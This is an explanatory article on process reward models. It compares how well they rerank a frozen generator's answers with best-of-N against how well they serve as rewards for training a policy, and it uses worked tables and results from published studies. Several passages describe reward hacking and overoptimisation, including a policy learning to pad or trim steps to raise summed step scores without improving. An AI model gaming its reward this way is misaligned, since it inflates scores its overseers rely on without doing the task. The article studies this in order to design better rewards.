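# Process reward models: gains from reranking answers versus gains from training the policy

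## How is a process reward model used to rerank answers, and how to train a policy?

A process reward model is a neural network that scores each reasoning step in a solution written by a language model. Researchers use it to pick one answer from many that a language model has already written, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Much of the evidence for process reward models comes from picking answers, and those gains may not carry over to training.

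### The policy and three ways to score it

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action given the situation so far. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) applies this to written mathematics. The situation is the problem plus the steps written so far, the action is the next step, and the policy is the language model that writes it. The policy is a frozen generator when the model's weights stay fixed and only its finished answers matter.

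A process reward model (PRM) scores the current step of a solution, given the problem and the earlier steps, usually with a number between 0 and 1. An outcome reward model (ORM) is also learned, but it scores the whole solution, and each of its training examples is labeled only by whether the final answer was right. A verifiable reward uses no learned model. A program compares the final answer with a known correct one and returns 1 or 0. This requires an answer key, which exists for training problems but not for new problems that somebody wants solved. A trained PRM needs no answer key, but it only predicts whether a step is good. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that PRMs therefore have the weaknesses of learned rewards, including that a policy can exploit them.

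### Where the step labels come from

Training a PRM requires solutions with a label on every step, which human annotators can provide. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. They treated all earlier steps as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. They discarded about a fifth of the data, mostly because annotators disagreed, which left 1,560 marked solutions to grade-school problems, with 9,856 step labels. Labelling solutions to harder mathematics requires more skilled annotators and costs more.

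The other source of step labels is sampling. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they cut a solution off after that step, have a language model complete it eight times, and check the final answers against the answer key. If three of the eight are right, the "soft" label for the step is 3/8, or 0.375. The "hard" label is 1, because at least one completion succeeded. For convenience, they trained their PRM on hard labels, with the standard binary classification loss.

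Labelling every step this way takes many completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses fewer by finding the first error with a binary search. The method samples completions from the middle of the solution, moves to the later half if any succeed or the earlier half if none do, and repeats.

The two sources of step labels measure slightly different things. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish labels for a step's correctness from labels for its value, the chance that a solution continuing from it reaches a correct answer. A correct step may not raise that chance, and a wrong step can still get a good value label if the model that completes the solution tends to recover from the error. Some developers combine the sources. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in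 *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe pipelines that start with a small human-labeled set and expand it automatically, or that send a step to a human only when the automatic signal is uncertain.

### Reranking with best-of-N

The standard way to rerank is best-of-N:

1. Sample N complete solutions to the problem from the frozen generator.
2. Run the PRM on each solution to get a score for every step.
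3. Combine the step scores of each solution into one number.
4. Return the solution with the highest number.

N can be large; Wang and colleagues used 256 solutions per problem, and Uesato and colleagues used 96. The usual alternative is majority voting, or self-consistency, which samples the same N solutions and returns the most common final answer without a reward model. Voting fails when the generator's most frequent answer is wrong, whereas a reward model can in principle still pick out the right solution if it occurs even once. Hybrid methods count each solution's vote in proportion to its reward-model score. Uesato and colleagues mostly used this weighted vote, which cut the error rate in their tests by about one percentage point compared with taking the top-scored solution. They also tried reranking after every step instead of at the end, which did slightly worse.

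Step 3 needs an aggregation rule, and three are common. The minimum, which Wang and colleagues used, takes the lowest step score, on the assumption that one bad step can ruin a solution. The product multiplies all the scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole chain is correct. The last-step rule keeps only the final score, which makes sense for a PRM like that of Uesato and colleagues, whose label at each step already covers all the steps so far. According to Liu and colleagues, the best choice may depend on the PRM.

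The choice can determine which solution ranks first. Suppose a generator writes three solutions to one problem, and a PRM scores their steps as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.410 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| B | 0.70, 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.665 | 0.95 | 1.65 |
| C | 0.90, 0.50, 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.441 | 0.98 | 2.38 |

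The minimum picks A, which has no weak step. The product picks B, largely because B is short and so has fewer factors below 1. The last-step rule picks C and ignores the doubtful step in the middle of C. Nobody reranks by the last column in this set-up, but it matters when the same scores are used as a training reward.

### Training on the same scores

In reinforcement learning the policy writes solutions to training problems, a reward function scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights so that well-rewarded text becomes more likely. The changed policy then writes the next batch. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, give an objective with a place for each kind of reward. In slightly simplified notation, for a problem q and a solution s with K steps, training tries to maximise the average of

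α · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) + Correct(q, s) − β · log[ π(s|q) / π_ref(s|q) ]

r₁ to r_K are the PRM's step scores, and α sets their weight. Correct(q, s) is the verifiable reward, which Gao and colleagues call the success reward. With α at zero, the policy trains on answer correctness alone. Other designs omit the Correct term. For example, the process-supervised method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, takes its reward only from the PRM's scores.

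The last term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training. π(s|q) is the probability that the current policy gives to the solution, and π_ref(s|q) is the probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(s|q)/π_ref(s|q)) over the policy's own solutions. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on text that the reference model would rarely have produced. β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many training set-ups with verifiable rewards now switch the penalty off entirely.

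An objective for whole solutions does not yet determine which steps deserve the credit. For that, reinforcement learning uses the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end:

G_k = r_k + r_{k+1} + … + r_K

A step's return excludes earlier rewards because the step cannot affect them. The general definition also shrinks distant rewards by a discount factor, but Lambert notes that work on language models normally sets this factor to 1, which leaves them unchanged. In solution A above, if the PRM is the only source of reward, the first step has a return of 3.20 and the last has 0.80.

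Whether a return of 3.20 is good depends on what the policy usually gets. The advantage therefore measures how much better or worse an action turned out than the average action the policy would have taken from the same point. The optimiser makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage's size.

Two algorithms are common in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the return from each point, and computes advantages from its predictions. It limits how far one update can push the policy by clipping the objective, which stops rewarding a change in an action's probability once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a narrow band around 1. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, says that unconstrained maximisation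 would produce excessively large updates. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, keeps the clipping but has no value model, and instead compares each solution with the average of a group of solutions to the same problem. It also adds the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss, whereas PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at each token (a word or piece of a word).

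### What reranking ignores and training uses

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the candidates. Squaring every step score in the table leaves the winner unchanged under all three rules. If 1 is subtracted from every score instead, a perfect step earns 0 and any other step gets a negative score, but the minimum still picks A and the last-step rule still picks C.

Summing the original scores ranks the solutions A, C, B, the reverse of the product's ranking, because every extra step with a positive score adds to a sum, while every factor below 1 shrinks a product. Subtracting 1 from every step's score changes the sums to −0.80 for A, −0.62 for C and −0.35 for B, which reverses the sum's ranking. A developer who reranked only by the minimum or the last step would never notice the difference between these two versions of the PRM. But a policy trained on the raw scores has an incentive to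 write more steps under the original version and fewer under the shifted one. It could therefore learn to hack the reward, raising it without getting better at the task.

Adding a verifiable reward does not always correct the ranking. Suppose only B reaches the right answer. With α equal to 1, B's total rises to 2.65, still below A's 3.20. B ranks higher only when α is below about 0.65.

GRPO centres the scores before adding them up, so subtracting 1 from every score makes no difference to it. In the process-supervised version, the algorithm pools the step scores of the whole group, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The advantage at each step is then the sum of these normalised scores from that step on. For the nine scores in the table the mean is 0.803 and the standard deviation 0.135, which gives:

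| Solution | Advantage at each step, from PRM scores | Advantage at each step, if only B's answer is right and that is the only reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10, −0.07, −0.05, −0.02 | −0.71 throughout |
| B | +0.32, +1.08 | +1.41 throughout |
| C | −0.22, −0.94, +1.31 | −0.71 throughout |

With the verifiable reward in the right-hand column, GRPO with outcome supervision gives all the tokens of a solution the same advantage, so C's promising first step and doubtful second step are penalized equally. If all three answers had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the group's average and the policy would have learned nothing from the problem. The PRM column singles out C's second step, and this finer credit assignment is the main attraction of process rewards for training.

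Training with GRPO also depends on the exact size of the scores. If C's doubtful step scored 0.10 instead of 0.50, best-of-N would still make the same three picks, because C already had the lowest minimum, was not winning by the product, and its last step's score would not change. In GRPO, the group's mean would drop, and the advantage of A's first step would rise from −0.10 to +0.67, the highest opening advantage of the three. The optimiser would then encourage A, which it had mildly discouraged, even though A and its scores are the same.

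Some methods avoid adding up step scores by training the policy on solutions selected with the PRM. In the process-based training of Uesato and colleagues, the policy proposes 96 candidates for the next step, continues from the one the PRM scores highest, and so on until it reaches an answer. The researchers then fine-tune the policy on these solutions and repeat the cycle, which is known as expert iteration. This method uses only the order of the scores, so it resembles reranking more than PPO or GRPO with step rewards do.

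### Two gains and their baselines

The reranking gain is the accuracy that best-of-N adds over a stated baseline. A gain over a single sample includes the improvement that any sensible use of N samples would bring, so majority voting and an ORM that reranks the same candidates are more informative baselines. Wang and colleagues report both comparisons.

The training gain is the accuracy that a policy gains from reinforcement learning when it gives one answer per problem. Comparing the trained policy with the untrained one shows whether training helped at all, and comparing it with a policy trained on another reward shows whether the step scores helped. Wang and colleagues measure accuracy with greedy decoding, where the policy always writes its most probable next token. They compare their PRM-trained policy with the untrained policy, one fine-tuned on sampled solutions with correct answers,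 and one trained by PPO on an ORM's scores. Gao and colleagues use a stricter baseline, the same reinforcement learning with the success reward alone. That reward depends on the correct answers, which majority voting doesn't use, so a PRM that beats majority voting at reranking may not improve on this baseline in training.

A single accuracy figure can also include both gains. Uesato and colleagues got their best results by first training policies and then reranking their answers with a reward model, and the final accuracy alone does not show how much the training contributed.

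## What do the reranking experiments establish?

The founding result on PRM reranking comes from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), which compared a PRM with an ORM and with majority voting on MATH, a dataset of high-school competition problems. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found that step labels and outcome labels led to similar final accuracy on grade-school problems. The OpenAI team used harder problems, a stronger language model and far more step labels.

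### PRM800K and the large-scale comparison

The generator was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions, solely so that it would write one step per line, and then froze it. They called training the generator with reinforcement learning "a natural next step" and deliberately left it out of their study.

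Human labelers read the generator's solutions and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. They used neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get that many problems, the team moved 4,500 from MATH's test set into training and tested on the remaining 500, a subset that later papers call MATH500.

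The team mostly showed labelers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current PRM rated highly, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. It retrained the PRM between rounds of labeling. Only about 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a correct answer. This skewed sample was poorly suited to training an ORM, so the team trained its ORM on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a dataset about ten times as large.

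The generator then produced 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The PRM's score for a solution was the product of its step scores, with neutral steps counted as positive. The team also tested the rerankers on 234 questions from recent physics, calculus, chemistry and mathematics exams, published too late to be in the generator's pretraining data.

| Test | Samples per problem | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
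|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 500 held-out problems | 1,860 | 69.6% | 72.4% | 78.2% |
| Recent exams, 234 questions | 100 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

On MATH, the PRM outperformed the ORM and majority voting at every number of sampled solutions, and its lead widened as that number grew. The rule for combining step scores into a solution score made little difference, and taking the minimum gave 77.6% accuracy. On the exams, the PRM scored highest in every subject, while the ORM did worse than majority voting in physics, calculus and chemistry.

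Drawing more samples also raises the chance that a wrong solution gets a high score from the reward model. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as N rose, while the PRM's did not fall on the same samples. The PRM still gave high scores to some solutions with subtle counting errors, including one that missed half the cases.

### A comparison fair to the ORM

The PRM's 5.8-point lead on MATH does not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions, chosen in different ways. The ORM's labels also marked a solution as correct even if it reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

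Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with small models, pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute. Here the large PRM took the place of the human labelers, which made labels cheap. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and the researchers trained three kinds of reward model on the same solutions:

- a PRM, on the large PRM's step labels up to the first error
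- an ORM, on solutions labeled correct only if the large PRM accepted every step
- an ORM, on solutions labeled correct if the final answer was right

The PRM and the first ORM were trained on labels from the same judge, the large PRM. The PRM's labels added only the location of the first error in each wrong solution. The PRM still did better at best-of-500, regardless of the number of training solutions, which is the paper's cleanest evidence that step labels produce a better reranker. The first ORM also beat the one trained on final answers, so part of the usual PRM advantage comes from not rewarding correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

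The same experiment may explain the near-tie that Uesato and colleagues found. A PRM trained on a few step-labeled solutions performed about as well as a reward model trained on many outcome-labeled solutions, and the PRM performed better when both were trained on many solutions.

### What best-of-N accuracy can and cannot show

A reranker cannot choose a right answer that the generator never wrote. The ceiling on best-of-N is therefore pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the N samples is right. If the generator solves a given problem with probability p, the chance that N independent samples include a right answer is

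1 − (1 − p)^N

If each sample has a probability p = 1% of being correct, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct is 8% at N = 8, 47% at N = 64, and nearly 100% at N = 1,860. At small N, even a perfect PRM can do little on hard problems. At large N, the samples probably include a correct solution, but the reranker has to find it among many wrong ones. Lightman and colleagues show a trigonometry problem that their generator solved about once in a thousand attempts, for which the PRM ranked a correct solution first out of 1,860. They picked the example by hand, but it illustrates how a reward model can select a correct answer that is too rare to win a majority vote.

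Best-of-N also grades only the final answer of the chosen solution, so a PRM gets full credit for choosing a right answer that rests on wrong steps. Such solutions are common on hard problems. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had annotators check solutions with correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematical language model from Alibaba. They found wrong steps in 5.1% of those solutions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 11.9% on MATH. On two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, they found them in 27.4% and 43.4%. A PRM that correctly marks such solutions down may lose accuracy at best-of-N if it instead chooses a sounder-looking solution with a wrong answer.

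Drawing more samples does not solve this problem. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read the solutions that a reranker chose and count a solution as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. Accuracy rose with N under both this standard and automatic grading, but the gap between the two remained. On problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, pass@N, the ceiling for reranking, was far above best-of-N under automatic grading. When people checked the reasoning, that ceiling was lower and much of the difference disappeared. Their standard is strict, since it rejects solutions that skip an essential step as well as those with a false one. The reranker in the AIME test was an ORM, but a PRM would have the same problem because it comes from the samples and the grading.

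### When best-of-N and error detection come apart

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested the same PRMs on reranking and error detection. For reranking, they used best-of-8 on seven mathematics and science benchmarks. A frozen Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the answers, and they multiplied each answer's step scores to rank it. For error detection, they used ProcessBench, in which a model must find the first wrong step of a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, so a model cannot score well by accepting or rejecting everything.

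The PRMs compared below were trained from the same base model on step labels from different sources. Two sets of labels came from sampling completions, as in *Math-Shepherd*, one from a larger language model's judgment of each step, and one from PRM800K's human annotators. The last column gives the share of errors that each PRM located in ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 | Errors located when the answer is right |
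|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 3.8% |
| Sampling (their own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 22.2% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 26.2% |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 38.2% |

All four PRMs, and seven that other groups had published, did worse at best-of-8 than majority voting over the same samples, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of their own sampling-based PRM, the judge-based PRM and the human-labeled PRM reverses between best-of-8 and error detection. However, the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data doesn't fit this pattern, since it was the worst on both measures. The best-of-8 scores also span only 1.6 points, while the error-detection F1 scores span nearly 28. A safer conclusion is that best-of-8 barely distinguishes PRMs whose ability to find errors differs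 by a factor of two.

Those small differences also depend on the aggregation rule. With the minimum instead of the product, the human-labeled PRM scores 65.6% and Zhang and colleagues' sampling-based PRM 64.1%. With the last step alone, the human-labeled PRM drops to 64.7% and the sampling-based one rises to 66.7%, just above majority voting. Zhang and colleagues explain that sampling labels estimate whether a solution will reach the correct final answer, so the last score already reflects the whole solution and multiplying the scores makes little sense.

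Some PRMs seem to get their reranking gains mainly by judging the final answer. In four of the published PRMs, including the original *Math-Shepherd* model, the lowest step score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer, and the lowest score largely decides a solution's rank when step scores are combined by taking their minimum or product. Zhang and colleagues conclude that selecting PRMs by best-of-N has made them behave more like ORMs. However, how often the lowest score falls on the last step is only a rough sign of this behavior. In the PRM they trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data, it fell there in under 10% of solutions, yet the model missed nearly every error in solutions with right answers.

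Their remedy was to keep a training example only when the sampled labels and the language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. In a test with three million examples, this filter discarded half the data and raised ProcessBench F1 from 40.2 to 66.5, but it raised best-of-8 accuracy only from 65.4% to 67.2%. PRMs trained this way were the only ones in the study to beat majority voting under the product rule. The table compares the larger of these PRMs with an ORM of the same size on the same generator.

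| Reranker | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 66.2% | – |
| ORM, 72 billion parameters | 68.9% | 38.9 |
| PRM, 72 billion parameters | 69.3% | 78.3 |
| Ceiling (pass@8) | 74.7% | – |

The PRM is about twice as good at finding errors, but its reranking is only 0.4 points better. With 64 samples and a slightly different set of benchmarks, the ORM scored 60.5% and the PRM 59.2%, although the ORM's lead depends on four problems from the 2024 AIME. In that same setting, majority voting scored 56.3% and the ceiling was 76.3%, so each reward model closed less than a quarter of the gap between majority voting and the ceiling.

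### Reranking results from 2026

Newer reward models rerank better, but part of the improvement comes from using a reasoning model as the judge. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that writes an analysis of a solution, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. They trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding only that last prediction, and left the generator frozen. The generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote eight solutions to each problem in five mathematics benchmarks. On average, majority voting scored 67.8%, a PRM trained on sampled step labels 69.2%, and the best version of the new reward model 73.3%. The new model therefore closed just over half the gap between majority voting and the ceiling of 78.1%.

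The small reasoning model underlying the reward model already scored 72.8% when simply prompted to judge the solutions. Training raised its ProcessBench F1 from 60.3 to 85.2, but its best-of-8 accuracy by only half a point. The selection method may account for some of this difference, because the trained model first discards solutions whose final answers it judges to be wrong and uses the step labels only to choose among the rest.

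Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, used their PRM to rerank between 8 and 128 solutions per MATH500 problem from each of six generators. A version trained without step labels averaged 74.2%, against 74.4% for the full version, but scored 9.6 points lower on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in solution steps. Best-of-N on standard mathematics problems is now a nearly uninformative test of whether a PRM can check steps.

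Outside mathematics, the reranking gain is less dependable. *MedPRMBench* (2026) used a medical PRM to rerank 64 answers to exam questions from each of three 8-billion-parameter generators. It found that, compared with majority voting, the PRM was "not a reliable standalone best-of-N ranker". Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores helped a little, depending on the generator. *PRO-Step* (2026) tested reranking on questions answered from retrieved documents, with up to 128 attempts per question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics PRM from Zhang and colleagues and a general-purpose PRM both performed poorly, often giving high scores to plausible reasoning built on invented facts. Weighting votes by the scores of a PRM trained to check claims against the documents did improve results as the number of attempts grew.

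### What a frozen generator leaves untested

Some safety methods make a model less capable, an effect known as an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because it rewards a model for reasoning that humans endorse and also gives better results. Their reranking experiments support the claim about results for the reward model, which chose more correct answers. They never rewarded a generator for its reasoning, so they could not show that doing so would teach it to reason better or more safely.

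Reranking also provides little evidence about the accuracy of most of a PRM's scores. In a pool of 1,860 solutions, the PRM can score 1,859 wrongly without changing the result, as long as the same solution still ranks first. Reinforcement learning on step scores, however, would use the PRM's scores for every solution the policy samples.

In reinforcement learning, the solutions would change too, because the policy would keep changing in response to the PRM's scores. In the OpenAI study, the same generator wrote the PRM800K solutions and the test solutions, so even the answers to the new exam questions resembled the PRM's training data in style. Zhang and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter PRM on solutions from two generators. It beat majority voting by 1.4 points on solutions from a generator of its own size, but fell 0.3 points short on solutions from one with 72 billion parameters.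 The larger generator's greater ability in mathematics may fully explain the difference, and nobody had trained that generator to score well with the PRM. Zhang and colleagues listed the best way to use PRMs in reinforcement learning among the questions they had not explored.

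## Why might a reward model that ranks answers well train a policy badly?

Reinforcement learning changes the policy in response to the PRM's scores, and it can move the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N can. It depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, usually has a stronger alternative to the PRM, and may not need the information in step labels. Any one of these differences could make a PRM that reranks answers well a poor reward for training.

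### How far each method moves the policy

Best-of-N behaves like a policy of its own. Given a problem, it returns one answer, with probabilities that differ from the generator's. To see how far apart the two are, sort the generator's possible answers by reward-model score, and let u be the fraction of the generator's output that scores no higher than a given answer. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, it has the density N·u^(N−1), which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

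KL = log N + (N − 1) · (average of log u) = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step holds because log u averages −1/N for the best of N samples. Measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, best-of-8 moves the answers by about 1.2. Best-of-1,860, the largest setting in the OpenAI study, moves them by about 6.5, roughly five times as far with more than 200 times as many samples.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a generator has two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-N then returns the better answer with probability 1 − 2^(−N), and the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when the N samples almost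 never repeat, as with long written solutions. Final answers repeat often, so their distribution shifts less than the formula suggests.

The formula Beirami and colleagues derive for best-of-N's probabilities also implies that best-of-N can multiply an answer's probability by at most N. If the generator writes a certain solution once in a million attempts, best-of-1,860 returns it at most 0.19% of the time. A reranker therefore scores almost entirely the kind of text the generator already writes, which is often the kind the PRM was trained on.

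Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. After enough updates, a policy can routinely write text that the original generator would almost never produce, so the PRM's scores for that text are extrapolations.

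### Overoptimisation curves

Overoptimisation means pushing up the score from an imperfect reward model until true quality suffers. To measure it cheaply, Gao, Schulman and Hilton let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judges. It compared pairs of answers to general instructions, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They then optimised against a proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the results:

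- best-of-N: gold score = d · (α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β·log d)

With both methods, the gold score starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. α reflects how quickly the score improves at first and β how quickly that improvement wears off, and each method has its own values for them. The best-of-N score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced overoptimisation.

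Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, selecting for a higher score partly selects for noise, so true quality still rises, but more slowly than the score.

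These results do not show that reinforcement learning is worse than best-of-N. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to get the same improvement, so the paper advises against comparing the two methods by KL. When the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores, the curves looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the best trade-off between gold score and KL, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. The further optimization that reinforcement learning allows is therefore most dangerous to a developer who can't tell when the gold score has peaked. In mathematics, a developer can usually tell by testing the policy on held-out problems with known answers.

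More recent work relates the safe distance to the amount of data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the choice of an answer as picking from a set of independent, normally distributed qualities with the help of M pairwise comparisons. They prove that the gain in true quality is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

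K is the KL budget, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more optimisation cannot help and may hurt. Doubling a large set of comparisons raises the useful budget by only about 0.7 nats. The team tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and a curve of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in performance. However, they optimised with best-of-N and by directly reweighting the original policy's answers, so they did not test the law on a policy that changes over many updates.

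Both studies used reward models that score whole answers and learn from comparisons. A PRM scores every step separately, so it has more chances to make errors, and training often adds these scores together. The general pattern of rise and fall probably applies to PRMs too, but the fitted coefficients do not. OpenAI's PRM was still ahead in accuracy at 1,860 samples, so its ranking held up under about 6.5 nats of selection from a frozen generator. That result is weak evidence of how it would score text from a policy trained to maximize its scores.

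### Order and spread

Even a reward model that never ranks two answers wrongly can train a policy badly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-N. If the model orders every pair of answers correctly, it picks the best of any N candidates, so no other reward model can do better.

In training, the gaps between the scores matter too, because they determine the size of the updates. Take the simplest kind of policy, which stores a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each possible answer and converts these numbers into probabilities. For an answer y, the gradient of the average reward with respect to its logit is

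π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward )

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and r(y) its reward. If all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, every one of these gradients is close to zero and the policy barely moves.

In an invented example, a policy can give three answers to a problem. X is wrong, Y reaches the right result through a faulty step, and Z is right throughout. One reward model ranks all three correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The other wrongly ranks X above Y but scores Z much higher than both.

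| Answer | Probability | True quality | Narrow reward model | Wide reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Z | 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

A single sample has an average quality of 0.25. The next table compares the two reward models from that starting point. "Initial speed" is how fast average quality rises at the very start of training, in arbitrary units.

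| | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality with best-of-8 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Variance of the reward | 0.000045 | 0.050 |
| Initial speed of training | 0.0007 | 0.0054 |
| Initial speed after dividing rewards by their standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The narrow model is the better reranker because it chooses Y over X whenever the eight samples include no Z. But the wide model initially improves the policy eight times as fast.

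Razin and colleagues prove two general versions of this. Their first theorem covers any language model that writes one token at a time. It shows that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, whether the proxy's reward or the true one, is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. The variance is measured over the initial policy's own answers and averaged across the training problems. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. Their second theorem shows that for any initial policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly, and an almost entirely inaccurate one that trains it quickly by giving a single good answer a far higher score than everything else.

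Both theorems assume exact gradients, calculated over all possible answers, but real training estimates them from a few samples. The second theorem also assumes a tabular policy, like the one in the example, in which learning about one answer does not affect similar answers. It shows only that such reward models exist, not that accurate reward models tend to have a narrow spread.

The team also tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on general instructions, treating an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. Five learned reward models ranked pairs of the policy's own answers correctly only 59–66% of the time. A sixth ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were artificially compressed, and the policy improved considerably more slowly with it than with the other five. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with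 reward variance, at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy, and negatively with accuracy alone. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one built to demonstrate the effect. Accuracy still mattered in longer training, where gains from the learned reward models levelled off sooner and true reward could start to fall.

GRPO normalises the rewards within each group of answers. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the narrow model's scores the same spread as the wide model's. In the example, the policy then learns four times as fast from the narrow model as from the wide one, because the narrow model ranks answers better. A narrow spread is therefore a much weaker objection to a PRM under GRPO than under an algorithm that uses the raw scores.

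But normalisation cannot recover a signal that was never in the samples, and in the example, 43% of groups of eight would not include Z. Normalisation also magnifies any noise in the scores. If a PRM's scores for two equally good solutions typically differ by 0.01, a real difference of 0.01 is as hard to detect after normalisation as before. Razin and colleagues make a similar point about estimated gradients, and in preliminary experiments they found that scaling up the rewards did not change their results. Their GRPO experiments compared different language models and did not include the compressed reward model.

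GRPO also pools all the step scores in a group before normalising them, which can cause a further problem. If a PRM scores early steps high and later steps lower in every solution, good or bad, the pooled standard deviation is large, and dividing by it leaves only small differences between solutions.

A third theorem from Razin and colleagues shows that the best reward model depends on the initial policy, because scores that separate one policy's likely answers may not separate another's. They found the same in experiments with several publicly available reward models and language models. A PRM that reranks one generator's answers well may therefore train another poorly, and its usefulness can also change during training as the policy's typical answers change.

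### What the reward model competes with

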